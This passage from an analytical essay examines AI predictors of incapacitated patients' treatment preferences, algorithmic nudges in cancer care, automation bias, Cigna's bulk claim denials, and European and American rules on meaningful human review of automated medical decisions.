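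This result is less impressive if most participants wanted CPR. In *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023) found that 65.2 percent of older adults in another sample from the Swiss part of the survey wanted it. If the proportion was similar among the 1,811, answering "yes" for everybody would have been right about 65 percent of the time. Using information about each individual would then have made the best model only about five percentage points more accurate.

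Meier and colleagues also found that only 9.3 percent of respondents correctly judged how likely a 70-year-old is to survive CPR outside a hospital, and that those who overestimated the odds were more likely to want CPR. A model trained on such answers learns to predict choices based partly on mistaken odds. Even a perfect prediction could therefore lead doctors to give CPR to someone who would have declined it after a short conversation about the odds.

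The experiment does not show that such a predictor can improve surrogate decision-making, though the researchers conclude that it does. The models were more accurate than partners on one hypothetical question, but nobody made a decision with a model's help. Relatives who saw the prediction might have ignored it when it was right or followed it when it was wrong.

### A thousand patients and two kinds of error

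A single accuracy figure also does not show which mistakes a predictor makes. Suppose 1,000 patients have lost capacity, and 750 of them would want resuscitation while 250 would refuse it. A hospital that resuscitates everybody is right about 75 percent of them, and its mistakes are 250 unwanted resuscitations. A hospital that follows a model that is right about 70 percent of the patients in each group resuscitates only 75 patients who would refuse, but fails to resuscitate 225 who would want it.

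| Policy | Correct decisions | Resuscitated against their wishes | Denied resuscitation they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resuscitate everybody | 750 | 250 | 0 |
| Follow the model | 700 | 75 | 225 |

Resuscitating everybody is more accurate, at 75 percent, but it overrides every refusal. Following the model protects 175 of the patients who refuse resuscitation but denies it to 225 who want it. Accuracy counts every error equally, so the hospital cannot use it to decide which policy is better. Following the model is better only if the hospital considers wrongly denying resuscitation less than about 78 percent as bad as wrongly giving it (175 divided by 225).

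Ahmad (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, thinks wrongly denying treatment is the worse error because it is irreversible, whereas doctors and relatives can still review the case of a patient wrongly kept alive. On that view, the hospital should not follow this model. But CPR often fails, so many of the 225 would have died anyway, and some of those who did not want it would survive in exactly the condition they had hoped to avoid. Ahmad suggests training models to avoid the worse error more strictly, but somebody has to decide how much worse it is. Patients could decide this for themselves while they have capacity, for example by recording that doctors should keep them alive if in doubt.

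The model might still be useful if it only informs people. It would predict refusal for 400 patients, of whom 175, or 44 percent, would refuse. A doctor who withheld CPR because of such a prediction would therefore probably be making a mistake. But the estimated chance that a patient would refuse would rise from 25 to 44 percent, which is a good reason to telephone her sister or search her records for a directive.

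### What tests of language models have found

Unlike demographic models, language models can use a patient's own words. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) reports on four workshops in Singapore with 15 people aged 40 or over. Participants told a program called ACPAgent which activities and goals mattered to them, and how much pain or expense they would accept for a longer life. They considered five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with a divided family. In each, they decided whether they wanted CPR, then read the program's recommendation and reasons and said whether they agreed.

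ACPAgent ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The researchers put each participant's stated preferences and latest feedback into the model's instructions, without fine-tuning it. Participants agreed with 65 of ACPAgent's 75 recommendations, or 86.7 percent, which is the figure Sim and colleagues report in their abstract. But in nine of those 65 cases, the participant had first chosen the opposite and accepted the program's answer only after reading its reasons. The program matched people's first choices in 56 of the 75 cases, or about 75 percent.

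Sim and colleagues list every choice, so a cruder method can be tested on the same data. A rule that recommends CPR in the two scenarios with the better prognosis, and not in the other three, matches 53 of the 75 first choices and uses no information about the participants. The comparison slightly favors the rule because it was chosen after seeing the answers, and 15 people are too few to measure a small difference. But the workshops provide little evidence that the personal information helped much.

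The nine changes of mind could mean that the program helped people think more clearly, or that it persuaded them to agree with it. Either way, the agreement rate partly measures the program's influence on people who could read its reasons and respond. An unconscious patient cannot do that, so the relevant figure for her is how often the program matched people's first choices.

An even higher figure, 85 percent, often appears in arguments for personalised predictors. It comes from researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind, who used two-hour interviews with 1,052 people to simulate each of them with a language model. Both the participants and their simulations answered questions from the General Social Survey, an American survey of attitudes and behaviour. Participants answered the same questions again two weeks later, and some of their answers changed. As Earp and colleagues explain in one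 passage of their 2026 reply, the simulations' answers matched participants' answers about 85 percent as often as participants' two sets of answers matched each other.

Elsewhere in the reply, they treat the figure as plain accuracy and say that 85 percent would be much better than most surrogates achieve. That comparison is misleading because the surrogates' 68 percent has not been adjusted in the same way. If participants repeated 80 percent of their answers, for example, the simulations would have matched only 68 percent of the answers (0.85 × 0.80). The adjustment is reasonable, since no predictor can be expected to match answers that people do not repeat. But if patients were equally inconsistent about treatment, the same adjustment would raise the surrogates' score to 85 percent too.

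Tests of this kind are still rare in medicine. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, researchers showed GPT-4 up to five of a patient's choices between donor kidneys and asked it to predict another. The 605 patients were artificial, generated by a statistical model of real patients' answers. A high score would show that GPT-4 can detect the patterns in that model, which real people may follow less closely.

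In *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* (2024), Balch, Chatham and colleagues reviewed 68 studies that used machine learning to predict patients' own later reports of pain, mobility or quality of life, mostly after orthopaedic or spinal surgery. They judged the models' overall performance poor to moderate. They hope that predicting how a patient would rate her life after a treatment will tell doctors whether she would want it, but patients do not always choose the treatment they would rate best. A Jehovah's Witness may expect to feel well after a blood transfusion and still refuse it, and another patient may accept a miserable year to see a grandchild born.

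### Objections and the proponents' replies

In *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025), Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues found 16 publications on predictors that use AI, with more arguments against the predictors than for them. Many of the objections repeat a few themes, and Earp and colleagues answer most of them in their 2026 reply.

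Some critics argue that respecting patients means basing decisions on their own reasons, which a correlation does not reveal. Earp and colleagues reply that if a grandfather does not want treatment in a coma with less than a 25 percent chance of full recovery, knowing this is useful even if nobody knows why. They add that a language model can generate possible reasons for people to check. For example, it might cite a 1990 email in which a patient wrote that he would never want to live as a friend's father did after a stroke.

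This example is a better argument for searching John's emails than for predicting his wishes. Once his family find the email, they can read it and judge whether he meant it, so the model's prediction adds little. A search tool would also be easier to test, because anyone can check whether the email exists. But it would not help with patients like Rana, who left no record of their wishes.

Earp and colleagues now say that a predictor should identify the treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, even if fear or weakness of will would have led her to choose differently. For example, a patient with a morbid fear of needles might refuse an injection that she needs to live as she wishes. This is a sensible view of what surrogates should do, but the Swiss researchers and Sim's group scored their systems against the choices people actually stated. If a model recommended the injection and the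 patient had refused it, such a test would count the recommendation as an error.

Critics also object that predictions about actual patients are hard to check. Earp and colleagues answer that relatives' predictions are no easier to check, so the methods should be judged by which does better on the available tests. They also suggest studying people who are about to lose capacity. Researchers could make predictions from earlier data, compare them with what the patients say shortly before losing capacity, and ask the patients again if they recover. This would be better than asking healthy people to imagine being in a coma, though it would miss patients who lose capacity without warning, as Rana did.

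The reply is a fair answer to people who trust relatives without question, but it does not show that either method is good enough to justify withdrawing treatment. If both are unreliable in a particular case, doctors may do better to rely more on the patient's best interests, or to continue treatment while they learn more.

The quality of the data raises further doubts. Ahmad notes that medical records often omit the wishes of marginalised patients, and that Black and Hispanic Americans are less likely than white Americans to have orders against resuscitation. This difference reflects both mistrust of doctors and different values. A model that learned it would treat mistrust as a preference, but requiring the model to recommend such orders equally often for every group would override some people's actual values. Researchers would have to check the errors separately for each group. Only six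 of the 68 studies that Balch and colleagues reviewed explicitly addressed fairness.

Personal data can also mislead because people post flattering versions of themselves online, as several critics point out. Earp and colleagues reply that people also give respectable answers when a doctor asks about their wishes in front of the family, and that patients should decide in advance which data a predictor may use. A hospital could run the model on its own computers to avoid sending private messages to an outside company. This would keep S's emails from the company, but her husband or parents may still learn what she wrote about them.

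The ethics committee of SIAARTI, the Italian society for anaesthesia and intensive care, raises many of these concerns in its position paper *Artificial intelligence in end-of-life decision-making processes* (Furlan, Zamperetti and colleagues, 2026). The paper responds to a 2024 suggestion that AI could search recorded conversations between doctors and patients, or build a profile of a patient from her purchases and social media. The committee objects that patients who know they are being recorded may censor themselves, and that transcripts leave out tone and facial expression. It adds that a system might discount a conversation because it differed from all the others, even if it was the one in which the patient finally said what she wanted.

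The committee also worries that doctors who are short of time and poorly trained for these conversations will leave them to the software. It rejects the 2024 proposal "in its current form" but calls its view provisional. Researchers could test its objection about unusual conversations by planting a clear change of mind in a set of transcripts and checking whether the system detects it. The worry that doctors will rely on the software is harder to answer, because a more accurate system would give them more reason to skip the conversation.

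Finally, critics fear that predictors will reduce families' say in decisions. The prediction may look like the answer, and relatives who disagree may feel they have to prove their case. Furlan and colleagues ask whom doctors should believe if the profile contradicts the family, and warn that such a conflict could make relatives doubt their convictions when they are already vulnerable. Earp and colleagues reply that families should normally be free to ignore the predictor, and that doctors already expect relatives to give reasons. They also hope that a surprising prediction would lead relatives to ask whether grief, money or their own values were influencing them.

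These replies are difficult to combine. If the predictor is optional, a son who wants his mother's house can decline to use it. If the hospital consults it anyway and makes him explain his decision, that may restrain him, but it will put the same pressure on an honest son who can predict his mother's choices better than the model can. A hospital could reduce the problem by requiring the family's agreement to use the predictor unless the patient had asked for it. The conflict doesn't arise for patients with no family, and 6 of the 15 people in the Singapore workshops could not name anyone they trusted to decide for them. Most of the 26 experienced surrogates interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* supported the idea of predictors but wanted surrogates to control how doctors use them.

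### Whether predicting a choice is the same as making it

A prediction that a patient would consent is not her consent, even if the prediction is perfect. If a doctor relied on one instead of asking a conscious patient, the patient would get the treatment she wanted without having chosen it.

Funer and Hempeler draw on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock to explain how an advance directive differs from a prediction, which is only evidence of what the patient would choose, however accurate it is. Buchanan and Brock argue that people misunderstand directives if they treat them only as evidence, because a directive is also an act by which the patient settles the matter in advance.

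Whether a directive counts as evidence or as a decision matters when it conflicts with a prediction. A man might refuse a ventilator in his directive, while a model puts the chance that he would now accept one at 90 percent. If the directive is only evidence, the prediction may outweigh it. If it is a decision, the doctors should follow it unless they have reason to think that he revoked it or did not mean it to cover this situation. People who have changed their minds without telling anyone will sometimes be worse off as a result, but if a prediction could cancel a directive, nobody could settle the matter in advance.

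A relative's guess is not the patient's choice either, so this is no reason to prefer relatives to predictors. A surrogate the patient appointed has a stronger position because the patient chose who should decide, even though appointed surrogates predict no better than others. The same would be true of a predictor the patient had chosen in advance, although she would need to know how accurate it was to choose sensibly.

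Funer and Hempeler conclude that developers should put at least as much effort into helping people record their own wishes as into prediction. Earp and colleagues answer that doctors have promoted advance directives for decades with limited success, and they cite a review that found no evidence that advance care planning influences decisions at the end of life. Some commentators suggest combining the two approaches by having a predictor draft a directive, which the patient would correct and approve while she still had capacity. Her approval would turn the prediction into a choice, provided she actually considered the draft. But people may accept a draft that differs from what they would have written unaided, as the nine changes of mind in Singapore suggest.

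### Predicting what a child will come to want

The difference between a prediction and a choice is especially clear with children. In *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026) consider extending personalised predictors to children. They begin with a case based on Hannah Jones, a British girl who refused a heart transplant although doctors expected her to die without one. She later changed her mind and had the operation, and at 18 she said she was glad she had.

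A predictor estimates what an adult who has lost capacity would choose now, given the values she held when she could last decide for herself. A young child has never held such values as an autonomous person, so a model could only predict what she will want when she is older. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore deny that its prediction can support substituted judgement, but they think it could help adults judge her best interests. If she would very probably come to regret a refusal, that is some reason to oppose it, though they acknowledge the view that young people who understand a decision have a right to be wrong. They see the most promise in predictions for children who can partly understand the decision but lack full capacity.

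Hannah's gladness is weaker support for overruling a child than it may appear, because she changed her own mind. A girl forced to have the operation might have felt differently. The treatment can also shape the preference the model is supposed to predict, since a child who receives a transplant may grow into an adult who is grateful for it. Researchers who tested the model on survivors would hear from many grateful adults, but they could not find out whether the children who refused had been wrong, because those children would probably have died.

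## Human sign-off: what laws require and whether it keeps the judgement human

People who propose algorithms for decisions about care usually add that a person will have the last word. Earp and colleagues say so of their preference predictor, and many insurers and hospitals say it of their own systems. Supporters and critics could both seemingly accept this compromise, because the algorithm adds accuracy while a doctor or official who can answer for the result makes the decision. But a signature shows only that somebody approved the output, possibly without thinking about it. The compromise has worked fairly well in cancer care, where algorithms have mostly picked out patients for doctors to talk to. It looks much weaker where the reviewer receives a finished answer.

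### Predictions that prompt a conversation

Many people with cancer die without having told their doctors what they want from treatment, partly because doctors expect them to live longer than they do. Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, tried to prompt more conversations about these wishes at nine cancer clinics in the University of Pennsylvania's health system. A model used electronic records to estimate each patient's risk of dying within 180 days. Every Thursday, 78 clinicians received an email showing how many of these conversations they had held and how they compared with colleagues. The email linked to a list of up to six patients due the following week who had the highest risks, provided the risk was at least 10 percent. On the morning of the appointment, a text message reminded the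 clinician to consider having the conversation, unless she had opted out for that patient.

The trial had a stepped-wedge design, meaning that all the clinics eventually got the intervention, but in random order. No clinic had it for the first four weeks, and two of the eight groups of clinics joined every four weeks after that. At clinics still waiting, the model ran without prompting clinicians, so the researchers could compare patients with similar risks. The trial included 14,607 patients, and clinicians recorded a conversation at 3.6 percent of appointments with high-risk patients without the prompts and 15.2 percent with them. Conversations also became somewhat more common with patients the model had not flagged, perhaps because clinicians got used to thinking about prognosis.

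*Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) followed the clinics for 40 weeks, by which time the trial covered 20,506 patients. The increase in conversations lasted. They took place at 3.4 percent of high-risk appointments in the control period and 13.5 percent in the intervention period. Among patients who died, the share who received chemotherapy or immunotherapy in their last two weeks fell from 10.4 to 7.5 percent. Intensive-care use, hospice enrolment and deaths in hospital did not change significantly.

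The size of the fall in late treatment is uncertain. The odds were about 30 percent lower in the raw figures, but 75 percent lower after the researchers adjusted for clinic and time period. Among the high-risk patients alone, the fall was not statistically significant. Treatment in the last two weeks of life rarely helps, but some patients want it, and the researchers did not measure whether patients received the care they wanted. *The PALLI-AI Framework* (2026), a checklist for AI tools in palliative care, treats this as the most important outcome.

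The algorithm in this trial only recommended a conversation and left treatment decisions to the patient and the doctor. About 85 percent of appointments with flagged patients had no recorded conversation, so clinicians felt able to ignore the recommendation. Ravi Parikh, one of the researchers, told Relias Media (*Tool Identifies Patients in Need of Serious Illness Conversations*) that a small number of physicians who believed in the intervention accounted for most of the increase in conversations, while others doubted that the flagged patients were really at high risk.

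Their doubts were reasonable. A patient with a 10 percent risk of dying within six months will probably survive that period. By the end of the follow-up, 35 percent of the high-risk patients had died, and 44 percent of all deaths had occurred among patients the model had rated as lower risk. Such errors are tolerable when a false alarm leads to a conversation a little early, but they would not be if a hospital used the same list to decide whose treatment to stop.

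### A referral that goes ahead unless the doctor objects

Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, gave the algorithm more power. They randomised 15 cancer clinics in Tennessee, with 562 patients who had advanced lung or digestive cancers. The algorithm was a points score based on national guidelines, and a researcher checked each result against the patient's records. At the intervention clinics, the patient's doctor received a message that a referral to palliative care would go ahead unless she opted out within 48 hours. If she opted out, she was to give a reason. If she did nothing, a nurse telephoned the patient and offered an appointment.

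About 44 percent of patients at these clinics saw a palliative care specialist within 12 weeks, compared with 8 percent at the others. Among those who died, 6.5 percent received cancer drugs in their last two weeks, compared with 16.1 percent at the other clinics, although this difference is based on only 20 patients. Patients did not report a better quality of life or feel more heard, but about half of those surveyed had stopped answering by 24 weeks, so the researchers could have missed a benefit.

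This arrangement gives doctors less control than sign-off, because an output takes effect when they do nothing. Doctors in the trial opted out for 10.5 percent of patients, most often because they thought the symptoms too mild. Parikh and colleagues read the low figure as a promising sign that clinicians accepted the system. It may be, but a doctor who never opened the message was also counted as accepting the referral. Patients were a stronger check, since 37 percent of those whose doctors had not opted out declined the appointment. An unconscious patient cannot decline, so the trial is no precedent for letting a recommendation to withdraw treatment take effect by default.

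Whether patients are referred by default may affect referral rates more than the tool does. *A novel referral system to optimize timing to specialized palliative care* (2026) describes a hospital where oncologists filled in a digital referral tool at every visit but still had to make the referral themselves. The proportion of patients they referred hardly changed, from 20 percent before the tool was introduced to 21 percent after. The study compared 380 patients at one centre before and after the change, so it supports this explanation but doesn't establish it.

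### How much the prediction contributes

Prompts can also work without a model that predicts death. The ASCO Post's *Two-Pronged Nudges Result in Timely Conversations Around Priorities of Cancer Care* reports a randomised trial of 1,051 patients, selected because they were starting a treatment associated with a poor prognosis. Within 60 days, clinicians recorded a conversation with 10.7 percent of patients in the control group, 16.7 percent when the clinician received an email reminder, 10.6 percent when the patient received a letter, and 17.3 percent when both were prompted. Only the combination differed significantly from the control group. An earlier trial of 4,450 high-risk patients, *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*, likewise found only a marginal improvement from prompting both.

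The ASCO Post reports that when the researchers searched the free text of doctors' notes as well as the official template, they found roughly twice as many conversations in every group. All these trials therefore partly measure how often doctors fill in the template.

*Enhancing goals of care discussions* (Poco, Shah and Malhotra, 2026) reviewed 51 studies of prompts to clinicians. Most of the studies did not involve a prediction model. In the randomised trials that the review could combine, prompts roughly doubled the odds of a recorded discussion (odds ratio 2.2). But the review judged none of the randomised trials at low risk of bias, and only two of the 51 studies measured the quality of communication. A doctor who records a conversation because a text message prompted her to may have listened carefully or may have read out a list of questions.

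Prompts have had mixed effects on outcomes beyond what is written in the patient's record. *Nudging clinicians to promote serious illness communication for critically ill patients* (2025) tested prompts in intensive care, where guidelines advise doctors to consider prognosis and offer comfort-focused care as an alternative. According to CAPC's *Clinical Trial Evaluates Electronic Nudges to Improve ICU Clinicians Serious Illness Communication*, the prompt to offer comfort-focused care raised discharges to hospice from 7.3 to 10.9 percent but did not significantly shorten hospital stays.

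### What the doctor adds to the prediction

Defenders of sign-off hope that doctors will accept an algorithm's facts and keep the decision for themselves. *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that comes close to showing this. Fifty-one oncologists read about three invented patients with lung cancer, estimated how long each would live, and said whether they would refer the patient to palliative care or discuss future care. They then saw an estimate from an imaginary algorithm and answered again. The share of their survival estimates that fell within a third of the benchmark rose from 55 percent by about 21 percentage points, but their recommendations hardly changed.

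The oncologists may have kept the moral question separate from the medical one, or they may have thought these conversations appropriate whatever the prognosis. Because the researchers built the algorithm's estimates around the benchmark, the experiment cannot show whether an oncologist learned from the estimates or deferred to them completely.

In *We want them to trust us, but can we trust them?*, Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues (2026) studied real alerts from their model, which identified hospital patients at high risk of dying. Doctors could record whether they agreed with each alert. In 1,830 responses over four years, they disagreed 15.7 percent of the time, more often when the patient was younger or less severely ill. Counting only the alerts that doctors endorsed was about as good at predicting death within 30 days as raising the model's threshold from 25 to 50 percent. Neither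 method was much better than chance at separating patients who died from those who lived.

This evidence, which has not yet been peer reviewed, suggests that the doctors added little accuracy. But when they agreed, they were much more likely to discuss the patient's goals, refer them to palliative care or change their resuscitation instructions. Agreeing may have committed the doctors to act, or they may have agreed mainly about patients they already meant to talk to.

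Clinicians who have not yet used such models expect to stay in charge of them. In interviews with 15 doctors and nurse practitioners in British Columbia between April 2024 and March 2025, many said they would treat a prediction as one more piece of evidence, and several wanted to remain free not to use it. They also worried that colleagues would stop thinking for themselves, or that institutions would cite a short prognosis as a reason to refuse treatment. One participant thought the algorithm could help when families suspect a doctor of wanting the bed for someone else, because the doctor could say that the prognosis was not her own opinion. However, this could also let her present her own decision as a fact she was only passing on.

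### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when other available information shows it is wrong. Researchers usually test for it by deliberately giving clinicians some wrong suggestions.

In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues reported a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI that covered how to evaluate its advice. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT, which they were free to ignore. Half received correct advice throughout, while the other half received advice that the researchers had altered to include errors in three cases. The first group scored about 85 percent and the second about 73 percent.

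Sarah Jabbour and colleagues had found a similar effect in 2023 among 457 American hospital clinicians who diagnosed patients with acute breathing failure. The clinicians' baseline accuracy of 73 percent rose slightly with advice from an ordinary model and fell by 11 percentage points with advice from a deliberately biased one. Some participants also saw images showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. These images should have exposed the bias, because the biased model relied on irrelevant areas, but they did not significantly reduce the loss of accuracy.

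Experience only partly protects people from following a wrong suggestion. In another 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms after seeing a classification they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right about 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 46 percent of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from about 80 percent to about 20 percent.

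All three experiments concern diagnosis, where researchers know the correct answer and can count mistakes. Nobody can count mistakes that way in the balance sheet for a case like Harish Rana's. A doctor might resist a machine's advice more firmly when a life depends on it and she has met the family. But if the machine wrongly advised that further treatment would be too burdensome, she would have no evidence against it as definite as an X-ray that contradicts a diagnosis. The experiments don't show that deference is worse in moral decisions, but they give no reason to assume it is absent.

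### Cigna's bulk denials

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described how the American health insurer Cigna refused payment for certain tests and procedures. A program called PxDx compared each claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considered the procedure necessary. If the two did not match, the claim went to a company doctor, who could reject claims in batches without opening the patient's file. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told the reporters. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

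Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine procedures, that it is simple sorting software and not artificial intelligence, and that the review happens after treatment, so nobody is refused care. The timing is important because an unpaid bill is a much smaller harm than a withheld treatment, but a patient who receives one unexpected bill may decline the next test. Whether the software counts as AI matters less, because a list that pairs procedures with diagnoses is an algorithm either way.

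Cigna's doctors formally had to sign off on the program's denials, but in practice the program decided alone. At 1.2 seconds each, signing 300,000 denials would take doctors about 100 hours, whereas spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours. The system saved money because the doctors did not exercise the judgement that their signatures certified. Most of the denials may have been correct under Cigna's policy, but the doctors did not spend enough time on them to know.

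Cigna's doctors worked in a process that gave them almost no opportunity to look at the cases, so automation bias is not a good explanation of what they did. The doctors in the experiments tried to answer correctly but trusted the computer too much. Training could help with that problem, but Cigna's doctors needed a different process.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a collision, the person nearest the failure protects the technology and the organisation behind it by absorbing the blame. One of Elish's examples is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots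 with a confusing emergency for which years of automated flying had prepared them badly. Many accounts of the crash concentrated on the pilots' mistakes.

A hospital that tries to close a responsibility gap, where nobody can fairly be blamed, can create a moral crumple zone, where people unfairly blame someone who had little control. Suppose the hospital requires a doctor to approve each triage ranking and gives her two minutes to do it. If a ranking is badly wrong, investigators will find her name on it. The hospital can say that a qualified doctor made the decision, and the developer can say that its software only advised her. The family can accuse her, but that will not improve the software or the rota.

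This does not excuse every reviewer. A doctor does wrong if she approves something she could have read but didn't, and she may do wrong by staying silent about a process that makes reading impossible. Managers who designed the process deserve more of the blame, since they could have changed it. Batôt and Belli list diffusion of responsibility among the risks of predictive tools at the end of life. At Cigna, each doctor could have treated the software as the real decision-maker while the company treated the doctors as the decision-makers.

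### European law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. Organisations may use health data in such decisions only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. The article therefore does not rule out letting a model decide about a patient's treatment if she wants this and explicitly consents.

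The word "solely" creates a loophole, because an organisation could avoid the article by having someone click "approve". European data protection authorities closed part of it in 2018 guidance. They said a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The reviewer, they said, must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in a judgment of 7 December 2023 about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had scored how likely a woman was to repay her debts, and a lender had refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, since otherwise neither company would be accountable for the decisive step. The German court that referred the case had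 observed that lenders almost always refuse a loan when the score is poor.

The court's reasoning fits some medical scores well. If a company sells a hospital a survival score and the doctors nearly always follow it, the company may be making decisions in the court's sense, whoever signs the form. But the ruling concerned a loan contract, and how far courts will extend it to clinical advice is uncertain. It probably wouldn't cover a score that doctors often depart from, as they did from the alerts in the Pennsylvania trial.

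The EU's AI Act regulates the design and use of systems that it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists systems for triaging emergency patients and systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits and services, including healthcare. Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

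These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for the Annex III systems in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as many medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

Article 14 requires more than a signature, but it mostly concerns what the overseer is able to do. A hospital could give a doctor an override button and a course on automation bias and still schedule her so tightly that she never uses either. The trial in Pakistan suggests that the course alone would not be enough. Regulators or courts will probably have to decide whether "support" in Article 26 includes enough time.

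### American laws on coverage denials

California's SB 1120, which took effect on 1 January 2025, applies to health plans that use AI, algorithms or other software to review whether care is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether care is necessary. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. The software must also use information about the individual patient and may not rely solely on group data.

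The last requirement gives legal force to a weaker version of Susienka's complaint that a patient deserves more than a report on people who resemble her. An insurer may use statistics about similar patients, but it must also consider the patient's own case. The law deliberately restricts software that refuses care but leaves insurers free to approve claims automatically. This is sensible where the main danger is wrongful refusal, because having people review approvals would cost money without protecting patients.

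Other states have followed with different wording. Maryland adopted rules much like California's in 2025. A Texas law in force since September 2025 forbids companies that review claims from using an automated system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly". Arizona's law, which took effect in July 2026, focuses on the medical director's review rather than the technology. Before an insurer denies care as medically unnecessary, its medical director must review the case individually, exercise independent medical judgement, and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

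The wording of these laws matters. At Cigna, a licensed doctor approved each denial, so a law that required only such approval would have changed nothing. Arizona's requirement of an individual review is harder to reconcile with rejecting fifty claims at once, but a regulator can enforce it only by finding out what reviewers do, for example from computer logs of how long they had each file open. State laws also have limited reach, because federal law largely governs the health plans that big employers fund themselves and the private plans within Medicare, the public programme for older Americans. The litigation over UnitedHealth's use of an algorithm to predict nursing-home stays concerns private Medicare plans.

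### When sign-off preserves judgement

A reviewer's approval is a judgement only if she could have reached a different answer. She needs enough time and information to notice when the algorithm's output is wrong for a particular patient, the authority to depart from it, and some assurance that she will not suffer for doing so.

The time a reviewer needs depends on the question. Spotting a misprint in a claim may take a few seconds, but weighing the burdens of a feeding tube takes longer. A hospital can estimate the minimum by timing doctors as they decide a sample of cases without the algorithm. If reviewers approve the algorithm's outputs in a small fraction of that time, they are probably not judging the cases themselves.

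A reviewer needs facts about the patient that the algorithm did not use. If she sees only a score, she can check only whether it is high. Jabbour's experiment showed that explanations of the score help less than one might hope. Batôt and Belli describe a system at an American cancer practice, Northwest Medical Specialties, which flags patients likely to die within 30 days and lists the main risk factors with each alert. The list helps a doctor see why the program flagged a patient, but she still has to ask the patient what he wants.

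Authority to override the algorithm is the easiest condition to write into a policy, and the AI Act does so. That authority is worth little if staff are discouraged from using it. Managers may track how often staff depart from the algorithm, or require a written reason for departing but none for agreeing. Parikh and colleagues deliberately asked doctors for a reason when they opted out of a referral to palliative care. That is defensible when the default is an offer the patient can decline, but it would be dangerous if the default were to end treatment. Negligence law can also discourage overrides, because a doctor who wrongly overrides a score has to justify her own judgement, while one who follows a wrong score can say she followed hospital policy.

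A hospital could remove most of this asymmetry by requiring reviewers to give a short reason for every decision, including decisions to agree with the algorithm. It would then also learn more from the agreements, since reasons that all repeat the algorithm's output would mean the reviewers are adding nothing.

Meeting all four conditions still does not guarantee that reviewers improve decisions. In an invented example, an algorithm makes 1,000 decisions that each have a correct answer and gets 100 wrong.

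| Reviewer | Wrong outputs corrected | Correct outputs overturned | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Overturns a random 10% | 10 | 90 | 180 |
| Catches half the errors and overturns 5% of correct outputs | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| Catches half the errors and overturns 1% of correct outputs | 50 | 9 | 59 |

With nine correct outputs for every wrong one, a reviewer improves accuracy only if she is more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a correct one. The third reviewer does much more work than the first and prevents only five errors. This supports Huq's warning that human reviewers also overturn correct decisions. It also shows that the rate at which doctors disagree, such as the 15.7 percent in Saleska and colleagues' data, is by itself a poor measure of the quality of their review. A hospital can measure that quality by inserting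 a few outputs it knows to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers catch, provided it stops the ones they miss from affecting patients.

Accuracy is only one reason for wanting a person involved. Susienka argues that the patient is owed someone who understands what the decision means for him and will answer to him for it. The first reviewer doesn't provide this even if the algorithm is always right, while the third may, because she has considered every case, though she has barely reduced the number of errors. A hospital that wants both accuracy and someone who can answer for the decision would do better to have her write down a provisional view before she sees the output, as the oncologists in Parikh's experiment did with their estimates. She can still defer to the algorithm afterwards, but she will know if she is changing her mind.

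Nobody can insert an output known to be wrong for the balance sheet in a case like Rana's, so a doctor's provisional view is the main evidence that they have judged the case at all. Forming that view takes about as long as deciding without the algorithm, so a hospital that adopted the algorithm to save doctors' time will be tempted to drop the step that keeps the judgement with them. If it cannot spare the time, it can still use the model as the Pennsylvania clinics did, to identify patients doctors should talk to soon.

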